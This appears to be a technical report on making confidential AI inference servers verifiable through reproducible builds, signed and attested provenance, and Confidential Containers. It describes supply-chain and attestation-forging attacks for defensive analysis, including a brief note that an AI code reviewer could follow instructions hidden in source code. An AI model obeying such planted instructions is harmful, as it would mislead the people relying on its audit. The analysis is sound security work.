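Some build processes do not fix exactly which code will run. NVFlare's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building*, a guide to preparing an Ubuntu image for Nvidia GPUs, tells the reader to clone a repository of GPU tools without naming a commit. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, reports that requests to the provider Venice are decrypted by a gateway that builds its code at boot, using a cache that persists between boots, so an outsider has no fixed program to reproduce.

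Nobody else can rebuild an image that contains the builder's private key or a freshly generated certificate. The VM should create such keys and certificates after it starts, or receive them once it has passed attestation.

### Choosing build tools for a GPU server

Nix addresses many of these causes by default. It runs each build in a sandbox, requires a hash for everything the build downloads, and stores each package in a directory whose name includes a hash of all its inputs. According to Trail of Bits, a forgotten dependency will most likely break the build during development, when somebody can still fix it.

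Nix does not guarantee identical bytes, however. Malka and colleagues found that, excluding a drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% of packages were reproducible in snapshots from 2017 to 2023, with an upward trend. In June 2020 the rate for Python packages fell to 6% because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled them. They tested each package with ready-made dependencies from Nix's cache, so somebody who builds everything from scratch might see more differences, although *Nix* (2026), a review of the system, argues that there would be few. The packages in Nix's minimal installation image, which volunteers monitor, have stayed above 95% since May 2019. At 95%, an image with 200 packages would still contain ten that differ, and one is enough to change M, so the service has to test its own image.

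The builder also has to use the build tool properly. Trail of Bits examined Intel's Nix-based build for the enclaves that sign SGX attestation reports. The build downloaded a precompiled development kit without checking its hash, and it ran in a Nix development shell, which lacks the normal sandbox.

Bazel, a build tool from Google, also tracks the hashes of its inputs and isolates each build step. It is better suited to building the service's own code than to building a whole operating system. Edgeless Systems' *Reproduce released artifacts* describes using Bazel with Nix to build Constellation, the company's confidential Kubernetes product. Edgeless still recommends that rebuilders use an ext4 filesystem, a reasonably recent Linux kernel and C library, and no AppArmor (a Linux security module), because it cannot rule out that the host machine may affect the result. The company also publishes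 the source code of the trusted components of its inference service, *Privatemode AI*, and states that the build is reproducible.

Yocto compiles an entire Linux system from recipes, which gives small images and control over every component. The confidential VM framework dstack uses it for its guest operating system, and *Computing measurements* shows how to rebuild dstack's Nvidia image with a script and then calculate the measurements for a given number of processors and amount of memory. But Flashbots, a company that runs Ethereum software in TDX machines, complains in *Beyond Yocto* that small changes can take over an hour to build, and that outsiders need hours and hundreds of gigabytes of disk space to verify an image. A dstack developer replied that their image takes about 30 minutes to build, or 45 with GPU support. Yocto images can also differ between builds. BuilderNet (2025), a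 related project, got fully reproducible TDX images only after fixing the build of the container tool Podman.

Flashbots moved to mkosi, which assembles an image from packages that a Linux distribution has already compiled. Tinfoil uses mkosi with Ubuntu. In a 2026 customer story, Ubuntu's publisher Canonical says that its snapshot service lets Tinfoil produce identical builds weeks later, and that one image runs on both AMD and Intel machines. The customer story is marketing, but the technique is sound. It makes images quick to build, and a security update may need only a new snapshot date.

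Rebuilding the image shows only which compiled packages went into it. To trace the image to source code, a reviewer has to rebuild those packages as well. Flashbots chose Debian partly because a separate Debian service, reproduce.debian.net, had rebuilt 95% of the distribution's packages bit for bit, including every one the company's image needed. A reviewer of an Ubuntu image needs similar evidence for Ubuntu's packages.

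StageX goes furthest in avoiding inherited binaries. Brousseau explains in *Reproducible builds made easy* that it distributes packages as container images pinned by digest, each signed by at least two people. It builds its compilers up from a 190-byte seed of assembly code to guard against an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984, in which a doctored compiler inserts malicious code into everything it compiles, including later compilers. Brousseau's company, Turnkey, helped fund StageX, and his comparison gives it 100% for reproducibility, against 90% to 96% for Debian, Arch, Nix and Guix. However, StageX uses the C library musl, whereas Nvidia compiles its driver libraries for the more common glibc. StageX therefore looks more suitable for a small component, such as the program that checks the GPUs at boot, than for the whole inference server.

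For the hospital's service, a pinned Debian or Ubuntu snapshot is probably the easiest starting point, with Nix or Bazel for its own code. In their FOSDEM talk, Poll and Meyer similarly recommended pinning distribution packages with a lockfile, building in a sandbox, and avoiding Dockerfiles, which do not restrict what a build step can do.

### Files that outsiders cannot rebuild

None of these tools can rebuild software without its source. Nvidia publishes the source of its driver's kernel modules, but it releases only compiled files for the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU and for many of the libraries that programs use. The service can pin these files. For example, a commit in *meta-nvidia* (kvinwang, 2026) set dstack's GPU image to version 595.58.03 of the driver stack, so anyone building from that commit should get the same version.

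The image as a whole can then be reproducible even though the rebuilder has only copied part of it. Brousseau makes the same observation about firmware in Guix. Copying still has some value, because if the hash matches the file that Nvidia offers to everyone, the service cannot have put a special driver on the hospital's server. But the driver handles every patient record that passes through the GPU, and the hospital has to trust Nvidia about what the driver does.

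Labeling the whole image "reproducible" hides this difference. Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility* grades each layer of the software separately. R0 is an opaque binary, R1 is code that people can read but cannot connect to the deployed file, and higher grades follow. A service could publish the grade of each layer with its image, along with the hash and supplier of every closed file.

A cloud provider's closed-source software can also make the image that boots differ from the one a reviewer has rebuilt, even if the rebuild is perfect. According to Practical CoCo's *Verification spectrum*, Amazon modifies the customer's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch.

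### What happened when researchers rebuilt 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often outsiders can rebuild such software. They studied software for trusted execution environments (TEEs), a term that covers both confidential VMs and SGX enclaves. They started with 232 candidates from a public list of open-source SGX projects and 35 from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept those that run in a TEE or contribute to software that does, that a customer can buy without first contacting the vendor, and that had been active since January 2020. This left 115 deployments: 95 for SGX, 15 for AMD's SEV-SNP, three for Intel's TDX, and two whose technology they could not identify.

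The researchers accepted either a published measurement or a released binary as a reference for checking a rebuild. Deployments lacked a reference more often than source. Of the 88 that lacked at least one, 59 published only source, 7 published only a reference, and 22 published neither. Nobody knows whether those 88 builds are repeatable, and a client could not verify them even if they were.

The researchers tried to build the other 27 from the public instructions. Two failed because a dependency was no longer available. Seven produced the right measurement without help, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing information, for a total of ten out of 115 projects. None of the ten was an academic project, so the researchers excluded the 31 academic projects and compared rates only for the other 84.

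| Build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of differences at least this large if the true rates were all equal. For build systems that probability was 0.012, low enough to suggest a real association. This does not show that switching to Nix would fix a project, because the first group has only seven members and a team that chooses such a tool probably cares about reproducibility already. Projects without a reference value also count as failures, so the rates partly measure what the teams chose to publish.

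The second test compared reproducibility across hardware. Of the projects tested, 6 of 65 were reproducible for SGX, 4 of 14 for SEV-SNP, and none of the three for TDX. The difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.099). Wilde and colleagues conclude that the problem is much the same on all three. This seems too strong, because with so few projects outside SGX, the test could easily miss a real difference.

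The researchers classify the undisclosed signing key of Secret Network's SGX enclave as an embedded secret, a problem that documentation cannot fix. They reproduced the project's newer confidential VM on SEV-SNP at version 0.0.25, but on TDX only MRTD and one of the four runtime registers matched. The instructions for the measuring tool were incomplete, but the researchers doubt that this caused the mismatch, because they ran the same command on the released files and on their own. The developers did not reply. A client should treat a partial match as a failure, since the mismatched registers may cover the kernel, the command line or the disk.

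The SGX version of Microsoft's CCF compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement until the developers revealed which directory their automated build had run in. The researchers reproduced the later SEV-SNP version from the documentation alone.

Two other projects, Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX, generate a new self-signed certificate with every build. The measurement covers the certificate, so even the developers cannot get the same measurement twice. According to the researchers, this was a deliberate shortcut to make deployment easier, and the projects could have injected the certificates after attestation instead.

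Missing documentation could also make a careful rebuild fail. For Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves, the researchers used the documented version of Ubuntu and got the wrong result. They needed an older Debian release and the developers' exact dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. Eleven projects remain unexplained because their developers never answered.

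Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and that maintainer's team will not release a build that fails its reproducibility test. Eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that others could replicate published results or a program's output, while three took it to mean that building the source gives the same binary. One maintainer said that an employee had spent five or six weeks making a project reproducible, and another estimated that reproducibility had taken 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a company that sells privacy. Another maintainer considered the task "virtually impossible" for confidential VMs because they contain so much more software, but the Secret Network VM on SEV-SNP is a counterexample.

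### Who will do the rebuilding

One objection is that users will never rebuild the image. Trail of Bits writes that hardly anyone verifies SGX builds, and the one maintainer who treats reproducibility as a selling point told Wilde's team that customers lose interest once they learn what verification involves. A hospital is unlikely to verify builds either.

But a few skilled people can rebuild the image for everyone else, as Wilde and colleagues propose. For example, a university, a security company and a patients' organisation could each rebuild every release and sign a statement that commit S gives measurement M. The hospital's client could then accept M only if at least two of them had signed. The service would have to corrupt two groups to get a false measurement accepted, and any honest group that got a different result could report the mismatch.

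Flashbots already offers a version of this with three levels of effort, described in *Building Trust Through Reproducibility*. The most demanding users can run a script that rebuilds every Debian package in the image, which takes several hours. Others can run a script that looks up the packages in Debian's own rebuild results, which takes seconds. Flashbots expects most people only to rebuild the image from the ready-made packages and to rely on others for the rest. When Flashbots described the quick check, it looked up the latest version of each package, which may not be the version in the image. The company planned to fix this by archiving Debian's signed results. It also states that several independent parties verify its images, but does not name them.

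Malka and colleagues say that to check software against independent builds, users would need signed results from independent builders, stores of ready-built files, and package managers that compare the two. They found that, with few exceptions, this infrastructure does not exist. *Attestable builds* (2025) argues that reproducible builds improve security only while independent builders keep checking what the vendor distributes. For example, a rebuild of last month's release does not verify the update a hospital's server received this morning.

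The rebuilders also need independent tools. If they all use the same prebuilt container and somebody has tampered with its compiler, they will all get the same malicious program and agree that it is correct. Trail of Bits raised this concern about MobileCoin, a payment network whose enclave build depends on a container image that the project supplies. Such images can be hundreds of megabytes, which makes them hard to audit. At least one rebuilder should therefore also build the compiler and other tools from source.

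Rebuilders need the source of an urgent security fix at once, but one of the maintainers Wilde's team interviewed warned that publishing it also shows attackers the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. A hosted service could update its own servers first and publish the source a few hours later. Until then, the hospital's client would have to refuse the new M or trust the service and accept it. The hospital should decide in advance which it will do.

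Somebody also has to read the code, since a malicious program can be reproducible. *Is private inference real yet?*, a 2026 review of inference providers, found that Phala's own models were running on development images with remote login configured for the operator. The login was part of a measured script, so reviewers could find it, but a client that only checked whether M matched a rebuild would still have connected.

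If the service keeps its source private, outsiders cannot rebuild it. An attested build, in which a confidential VM compiles the code and the hardware signs the result, can help, but it still needs rebuilders. In *Kettle* (2026), one such system, the build machine's own image must be reproducible so that a verifier can recognise a genuine build machine without trusting its operator.

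## Proving a build's origin without rebuilding it

When the source is private or honest builds differ, the hospital needs evidence from the original build that commit S produced the image with digest D. A build company can sign a statement confirming this, a processor can sign one from inside a confidential VM, or the compiler can run in a way that produces a mathematical proof. Each option replaces trust in the inference service with trust in something else. With any of them, someone still has to compute M from the image.

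### Signed provenance from a hosted builder

Many projects build their software on a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions. The platform fetches the source, runs the project's build script on one of its machines, and can sign provenance for the result. The *Build* track of the SLSA 1.2 specification grades how hard that provenance is to forge.

| Level | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
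| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that is not in the public repository |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering with the file after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from build scripts | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen credentials |

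At SLSA Level 2, the build script may run on the same machine as the software that generates the provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who controls that machine and gets the platform to sign false information. At Level 3, one build must not be able to influence another, even within the same project.

The provenance is an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software: a statement identifies files by their digests, names the type of claim, and then makes the claim. Shortened, and with invented values, the provenance for the hospital's server image might look like this:

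| Field | Example | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| subject | server-disk.img, SHA-256 7c1f… | Compares the digest with D and ignores the file name |
| buildType | mkosi image build, version 1 | Uses it to interpret the parameters |
| externalParameters | repository inference-server, branch main | Checks every value and rejects unexpected ones |
| resolvedDependencies | inference-server at commit a1b2…; Ubuntu snapshot, SHA-256 93e0… | Finds the exact commit S and the packages that the build used |
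| builder.id | the build company's hosted machines | Decides whether to trust this builder |

The external parameters record what somebody asked the platform to build, and the resolved dependencies record what it fetched. The verifier needs both because a branch such as main can later point to a different commit. According to SLSA, the list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at Level 3, so a build script could download a program that is not listed in the provenance. The verifier must also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, or one company could sign provenance for builds on another company's platform.

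The platform generates all of this information from Level 2 upwards, except that it may let the build script supply the output digest. The risk from this exception is limited, because a hostile script that supplies the digest of a file it did not build could also have built that file, and in both cases the provenance points to the source that contained the script.

### What a valid signature can hide

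Level 3 protects the provenance from the platform's customers, but the platform can still sign anything. An attacker or employee who controls it could build from altered sources, as the SolarWinds attackers did, and sign provenance that lists the reviewed commit as the source. The signature would be valid, and only a rebuild would expose the mismatch. SLSA defines builder.id as covering everyone and everything the verifier must trust, including the hardware and the people who run the service.

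This is a deliberate tradeoff in SLSA to make checking software at scale practical. Engineers examine a few platforms closely, and programs then check the signatures on the many artifacts those platforms produce. This helps the hospital if the build company is independent of the inference service. If the service runs its own builder, the staff the hospital distrusts control the signature.

Two attacks in 2026 showed that provenance can be valid even when the software is malicious. In May, attackers compromised 84 released files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and their worm spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers poisoned a build cache, extracted a login token from a build machine's memory, and used it to sign through Sigstore, a public signing service. Several reports described the resulting provenance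 as Level 3, but SLSA replied that the platform had not met that level's isolation requirements. That seems right, since Level 3 forbids build steps from accessing signing secrets. However, a client that trusted the claimed level without checking it would have accepted the packages.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in June attackers used an employee's compromised GitHub account to push malicious commits to Red Hat's repositories. The commits were outside the repositories' normal history, so nobody reviewed them. The real build system then built at least 32 packages with valid and accurate provenance. Better isolation would not have stopped this attack, but a client could have rejected the packages by comparing the commits named in their provenance with a list of reviewed ones. The hospital's client needs such a list because valid provenance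 shows only that a known builder built something.

### Attested builds

A draft SLSA track would have build platforms check the build machine at boot against known good values. Attested builds also give outsiders evidence of which machine image performed the build, so they no longer have to rely on the platform's word. *Attestable builds*, by Hugenroth and three colleagues in Cambridge and Linz, sets out a design that treats the build platform, the cloud company and the build script as untrusted. It works as follows:

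1. The host starts a fresh confidential VM from a public image with a known measurement.
2. A small program in the VM, here called the observer, starts a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the programs in it away from the rest of the VM.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source and build instructions, hashes them, and sends the hash to the observer.
4. The observer stores this source hash and refuses to accept another. Only then does the project's build script start.
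5. When the build finishes, the sandbox sends the observer the hash of the artifact.
6. The observer requests a hardware-signed report covering the VM's image, the source hash and the artifact hash.
7. The host publishes the report in a transparency log and destroys the VM.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware protects the VM from the host but does not protect programs inside the VM from one another. A build script can run any code, so if it could reach the observer's memory, it could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless commit. The launch measurement would not reveal the change, because it covers only what the VM loaded at the start. The artifact hash can safely come from the build script, because the user compares it with the file they received.

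The researchers' prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A project that already uses GitHub Actions can typically adopt it by changing fewer than ten lines of configuration. The researchers used it to build nine small programs and two large ones, the Clang compiler and the Linux kernel. Five of the small programs were Debian packages that were still not reproducible. They tried two sandboxes, an ordinary container system called containerd and a stricter one called gVisor, which intercepts every request a program makes to the kernel.

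| Build | Ordinary sandboxed build | Attested, containerd | Attested, gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs together | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Together, the programs took 14% longer to build with containerd and 62% longer with gVisor, not counting an average of 42 seconds to start the VM. NeoVim built faster with containerd than outside the VM, probably because the VM keeps all its files in memory. At these rates, an image that takes 30 minutes to build would take about 35 minutes with containerd and 49 with gVisor. The added time is small compared with the weeks a team may need to make a build reproducible. A service can also avoid most of the startup delay by keeping a few VMs running.

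The verifier now has to trust the chip maker, or Amazon for the prototype, because Nitro's trusted components sit outside the main processor. The verifier also has to trust the builder's image, including its compilers and the sandbox. Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a formal model of the protocol, found attacks when the verifier skipped checks and none when the verifier performed them. The model assumes trustworthy hardware, so it cannot show how likely a hardware failure is.

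Attested builds depend on the VM's integrity more than its secrecy. An attacker can't change the artifact just by reading the build's memory; they have to interfere while the build is running. If they also obtain the key that signs reports, however, they can forge a report for a different artifact. The report includes the firmware version, so if a flaw is later found in that version, clients can reject artifacts built on it and the service can rebuild them on patched machines.

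The design would also have made the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, easier to detect. The attacker put a malicious build file in the release archive but not in the repository. With an attested build, the attacker would have had to put the file in the recorded source, where it could have been found if someone had reviewed that source.

If the build is reproducible, a service can combine the two methods by running the same build on confidential VMs from, say, AMD, Intel and Arm. The client accepts the artifact only if all three attestation reports contain the same hash. An attacker would have to break all three vendors' hardware, so the client does not need to decide which vendor to trust. Ordinary rebuilders cannot easily offer this assurance, because outsiders do not know what machines they use or whether those machines share a flaw.

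### Kettle and the hostile build script

*Kettle* keeps SLSA's provenance format but uses an attestation report in place of the platform's signature. Its authors, André Arko and Amean Asad, work for Confidential.ai, the company behind the product, and their paper describes a design without measuring its performance. Each build runs in a fresh VM on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Kettle records the commit, dependencies, compiler and build tools, runs the build, and writes the provenance. It then fills the 64 bytes of report data with

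SHA-256(provenance) || nonce

with 32 bytes for each value. The nonce is a number that the person requesting the build chooses and uses only once. It lets them recognise a replayed report from an earlier build. A verifier then performs three steps:

1. Check that the report's signature leads back to AMD or Intel, that the launch measurement is on a list of accepted Kettle releases, and that the nonce is the expected one.
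2. Hash the provenance and compare the result with the first 32 bytes of the report data.
3. Hash the artifact and compare the result with the digest in the provenance.

These steps show which provenance belongs to the artifact. The hospital's client must also check that the provenance identifies the reviewed commit. The nonce is less useful to the hospital than to the person who requested the build, because the hospital wants to know where the artifact came from and can accept a month-old build.

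The signing key stays in the processor, so a build script cannot steal it the way the TanStack attackers stole a token. But the script may not need the key, because it runs in the same VM as the software that writes the provenance, and Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. The Kettle paper describes plans to add one, along with access controls and system-call filters. It states that the cryptographic chain holds without the access controls and filters.

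This seems too optimistic if the build script is hostile. Suppose the inference service's staff write a malicious server program and submit it to a genuine Kettle VM. Its build script takes control of the VM, writes provenance that pairs the malicious image with reviewed commit S, and requests a report containing the hash of that provenance. The launch measurement is still correct, the report data matches the provenance, and the provenance matches the image, so all three steps succeed.

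The staff can submit any other source to the same builder, so they do not need to hide anything in the reviewed source. For the attack to work, the script must gain enough control over the VM to alter Kettle's records or request its own report. Linux's ordinary permissions might prevent that, but the hospital would be relying on them. The observer in *Attestable builds* blocks the attack by fixing the source hash before the script runs, provided that the script cannot escape the sandbox.

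The missing sandbox also weakens the paper's claim that Kettle meets SLSA Level 3. The paper argues that the build never runs alongside the software controlling it, because that software starts each build from a separate VM. But it says elsewhere that Kettle writes the provenance inside the build VM, a step that Level 3 is supposed to protect from the build script.

A smaller weakness comes from Git, which identifies files, directory trees and commits by their SHA-1 hashes. Researchers have shown how to create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The Kettle paper argues that recording the hashes of both the commit and the tree reduces the risk, because an attacker would have to forge both. This does not help if two files collide, because a tree refers to each file by its hash, so swapping the files leaves the tree and commit hashes unchanged. The service's operator writes its source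 code and could prepare such a pair. Hashing every file with a stronger function, which the paper suggests as a future improvement, would solve the problem.

### Who built the builder

To check an attested build, the hospital needs the launch measurement of a genuine build VM. If the builder's operator supplied it, the hospital would again have to trust an unexplained hash. *Kettle* reports that an earlier system, Automata Network's TEE Compile, does not specify how a verifier should obtain this measurement independently.

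Kettle makes its builder image reproducible, even if the software it builds is not. Each Kettle release uses the StageX toolchain, so anyone can rebuild the image from public source, compute its launch measurement, and add it to their list of accepted builders. A client that does not want to do this can use a signed list from a third party it trusts. Rebuilders only need to rebuild the image once per Kettle release, and the result covers every product built with that release.

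*Attestable builds* likewise recommends a reproducible first image, starting from as little existing code as possible. Otherwise, the builder could contain a doctored compiler of the kind Thompson described, and the hardware would still sign its output. The builder has the same firmware problem as the inference server, so it should run on a rented physical server or on a cloud with reproducible firmware.

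### Mathematical proofs of compilation

Anyone who relies on an attested build has to trust the processor that signs it. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) remove the need to trust the processor's maker by running the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This program simulates a simple processor and proves that it executed every instruction correctly. It translates each instruction, register change and memory access into algebraic equations, then proves that the equations have a solution without listing every step of the execution.

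The builder and the verifier agree on a compiler, which they identify by its hash. The builder then compiles the program and produces a receipt containing the proof, the source's hash and the compiled output. The verifier hashes the source, compares the result with the hash in the receipt, and checks the proof against the compiler's hash. "Zero-knowledge" refers to an optional ability to hide the details of a computation, which this method does not need because the source, compiler and output are all public.

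They tested the method on 200 randomly generated C programs and on individual source files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL (31 files) and libsodium (21 files).

| | Random programs | OpenSSL | libsodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest file | 83 KB | 8.6 KB | 20 KB |
| Median normal compilation | 9 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Median compilation with proof | 79 s | 81 s | 82 s |
| Longest compilation with proof | 979 s | 105 s | 137 s |
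| Median time to check the proof | 50 s | 49 s | 49 s |
| Largest receipt | 114 MB | 2.7 MB | 9.2 MB |

All 252 files compiled, and verification failed, as it should, whenever the researchers substituted the compiler, changed the source or output, or reused a receipt. However, they had chosen library files that their compiler, ChibiCC, could handle. ChibiCC is an educational compiler of about 10,000 lines, and the files contained no embedded assembly code or complex macros. It compiled each file separately into assembly code, so the proofs do not cover linking the files into a program or building a disk image.

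Ron and Monperrus present fast checking as an advantage of the method. Checking the proof was faster than producing it, but took thousands of times longer than recompiling the file, so a verifier who has the source and the agreed compiler would do better to recompile. Checking might become the faster option for large programs, because the time it took barely grew with file size, but producing the proof would then be slow. Compiling with a proof took roughly 11 more seconds for each additional kilobyte of source, so a megabyte would take about three hours, even with this small compiler. An inference server contains far more code and needs compilers that do much more work.

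For now, the method could at most cover a small, critical file, such as the code that compares hashes at boot. The verifier would still have to trust the proof system, its implementation and the compiler. The researchers consider it practical for the builder to supply the compiler, but a verifier who does not examine it has proof only that an unknown program produced the output.

### When the source is private

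The model owner may not want to publish the server's source. An attested build can still prove which source hash led to which image, but the code must reach the build VM without the VM's operator reading it. *Kettle* describes an optional procedure for this. The model owner sends a nonce when requesting the VM, and the host puts it in the host data field. The VM creates an encryption key pair and requests an attestation report containing the nonce and the hash of the public key. If the report is correct, the model owner sends the source over a connection that ends inside the VM. A later report covers the provenance as usual.

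The hospital would then know that M came from a certain private source, but not whether that source copies patient records to a third party. *Attestable Audit*, an October 2026 paper by Takuma Imamura of the company Acompany, proposes running automated audits inside trusted hardware too. The developer obtains two certificates, each an attestation report with a hash in its report data:

build certificate: H(h_S, h_C, m_B)

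audit certificate: H(h_S, h_C, h_A, audit settings, verdict)

Here H is a hash function, h_S is the hash of the private source, h_C is the hash of the build configuration, and m_B is the measurement that the finished server should report. The value h_A is the hash of any private material that the audit needs, such as a formal proof. The audit settings and the verdict are public.

In the protocol, the developer obtains both certificates, deploys the server, and sends the certificates to the hospital. The hospital's client then gets M from the live server, verifies both certificates, and checks that M equals m_B and that the certificates contain the same h_S and h_C. These checks prevent the developer from presenting an audit of harmless code alongside a build of different code.

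The design assumes that the developer may cheat and that the hospital follows the protocol but would like to learn the secret code. Both must trust the hardware. The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, and the hospital must be able to derive their measurements independently. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host them, because a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to extract its signing key.

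The value of the verdict depends on the audit. A formal proof can establish a precise property under stated assumptions, while a fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, can show only that it found no failure during the test. The developer can also run many audits and present only the favourable ones. The hospital should therefore specify in advance which audits it requires and what settings they must use. It should also ask whether they cover the program's dependencies, since an audit may examine only the developer's own code.

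Fuzzing creates the same danger as a hostile build script, because the auditor runs the developer's code, which could take over the auditor and forge its verdict. An auditor that runs code therefore needs an inner sandbox. An auditor that only reads code avoids this attack, though an AI reviewer might follow instructions that the developer has hidden in the source.

The evidence so far is very limited. Imamura's prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, and runs Bandit, a tool that searches for common security mistakes, inside an Intel SGX enclave. It then produces a genuine report containing the script's hash and the verdict. The prototype does not implement the build certificate or the hospital's side of the protocol, and the paper gives no timings. Bandit's verdict would also be far from enough to show that a server keeps patient records private.

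The same method could be more useful for private model weights. An auditor in a confidential VM with a suitable GPU could run a benchmark on the weights, such as a test of resistance to malicious instructions, and certify the score along with a hash of the weights. An open-source inference server would hash the weights it loads and include that hash in its own evidence. The hospital could then check that the two hashes match and learn how the model performed without seeing the weights. No build certificate is needed because the auditor tests the weights directly.

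Certificates of this kind remain usable until someone finds a flaw in the hardware or firmware that issued them. The developer then has to repeat the build and the audit on a repaired machine. If the build is not reproducible, the new server has a different measurement and the developer has to redeploy it. A reproducible build avoids redeployment, even when the source is secret, because only the certificate changes.

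### Choosing among the methods

For an inference server with public source, independent rebuilding still gives the strongest evidence, and adding signed provenance from an outside build company takes little extra work. An attested build is better for components that the service cannot make reproducible or will not publish, as long as the builder has an inner sandbox and a reproducible image. Zero-knowledge compilation and attested audits are not ready to serve as the main evidence.

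| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Cost | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuild | At least one honest rebuilder, and the compiler | Possibly weeks of work to make the build reproducible | Rebuilds the image or checks the rebuilders' signatures |
| Signed provenance, Level 3 | The build platform, its staff and its hardware | Little for a project whose platform already qualifies | Checks the signature, builder, parameters, commit and digest |
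| Attested build with a sandbox | The chip maker, the builder's image and the sandbox | About 42 s, plus 14% to 62% of the build time | Checks the report, the builder's measurement, both hashes and the log entry |
| Kettle without a sandbox | The chip maker, Kettle's image and every build script it runs | No published timings | Performs Kettle's three steps and checks the commit |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system, its implementation and the compiler | About 80 s for a typical small file | Spends about 49 s checking each file's proof |
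| Attested build and audit of private code | The chip maker, the public builder and auditor, and the audit tools | No published timings | Checks both certificates and compares them with the live server's M |

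## Binding containers that arrive after boot with Confidential Containers

Good records of where the server image came from help the hospital only if the live machine's attestation report covers that image. In the cases so far it does, because the VM boots from the image. Many services instead package their programs as containers, each holding a program and the files it needs, and use Kubernetes to run them across a group of machines. Its control plane accepts a description of what should run, chooses a machine, and instructs it to download the container images. If the containers run in a confidential VM, they arrive after it has booted, so M cannot include them.

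Kubernetes deploys containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network and storage. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) explains that the contents of a pod are hard to predict. Kubernetes can create, delete and update containers while the pod runs, and the control plane edits the pod descriptions it receives, for example by adding environment variables. The hospital has no reason to trust the control plane, since the service or its cloud company runs it.

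Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs each pod in its own confidential VM. It builds on Kata Containers, which isolates pods from one another by putting them into VMs. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) explains that the project treats the control plane as untrusted, so software inside the VM has to verify any pod description before using it.

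### One inference pod from deployment to key release

Suppose the service runs its inference server as a pod and stores the model weights encrypted, so only an approved pod can use them. It keeps the decryption key in Trustee, the project's software for checking evidence and releasing secrets. Trustee has three parts. The key broker service receives requests and hands out secrets, the attestation service checks the evidence, and the reference value provider service stores the expected measurements.

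The pod's VM starts from a guest image, a minimal Linux system containing the kata-agent, which starts containers when the host asks it to, and a few programs for attestation. Confidential Containers (2024) lists what the measurements of this image have to cover: the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the root filesystem. Reviewers can predict M for the guest image as they would for any other VM. The deployment then proceeds as follows:

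1. The service submits a pod description that names the server image by its digest. Attached to it is a configuration document called initdata.
2. The control plane picks a machine. The Kata runtime on that machine starts a confidential VM from the guest image and gives the hardware a hash of the initdata.
3. A program in the guest hashes the initdata it received, compares the result with the hash the hardware holds, and stops the pod if they differ.
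4. The host asks the kata-agent to create the server's container. The agent looks up the request in a policy contained in the initdata.
5. The guest downloads the container image itself and checks it against the digest.
6. The attestation agent, another program in the guest, sends the attestation report and the initdata to the key broker.
7. The key broker passes the evidence to the attestation service, which verifies the hardware's signature, compares the measurements with the reference values, and returns a signed token with its verdict.
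8. The key broker applies a second policy to the token. If the policy permits, it sends the key to the guest, which decrypts the weights.

A pod may have to contact Trustee sooner. According to Red Hat, which sells a version of Trustee, a guest that needs a key to decrypt a container image or check its signature must pass attestation before it can start the container.

### What initdata adds to the report

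Pods that use the same guest image can have the same M even if they run different containers. Confidential Containers' *Features* warns of "evidence factory" attacks that exploit this. An attacker starts their own pod on the same guest image, generates a key pair, and requests a report from the hardware with the hash of their public key in the report data. The report is genuine and M is correct, so a client that checks nothing else would send its records to the attacker.

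Initdata makes the reports distinguishable. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* defines it as a text file with a version, the name of a hash algorithm, and a set of named documents. These documents include the agent policy, Trustee's address, and settings for downloading images. The service compresses the file and attaches it to the pod description. The file's hash goes into the host data field on AMD's chips and into a similar field, MRCONFIGID, on Intel's.

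The host data field fits a SHA-256 hash, and the 48-byte MRCONFIGID field fits a SHA-384 hash. A Red Hat bug report describes an initdata check that failed because the instructions mixed the two algorithms. Users can choose either algorithm because Kata adjusts for the size of the field, but the chip's native algorithm is easier to work with. On clouds that offer a virtual TPM instead, the attestation agent records the hash in a TPM register after launch, so a verifier also needs a reason to trust that TPM.

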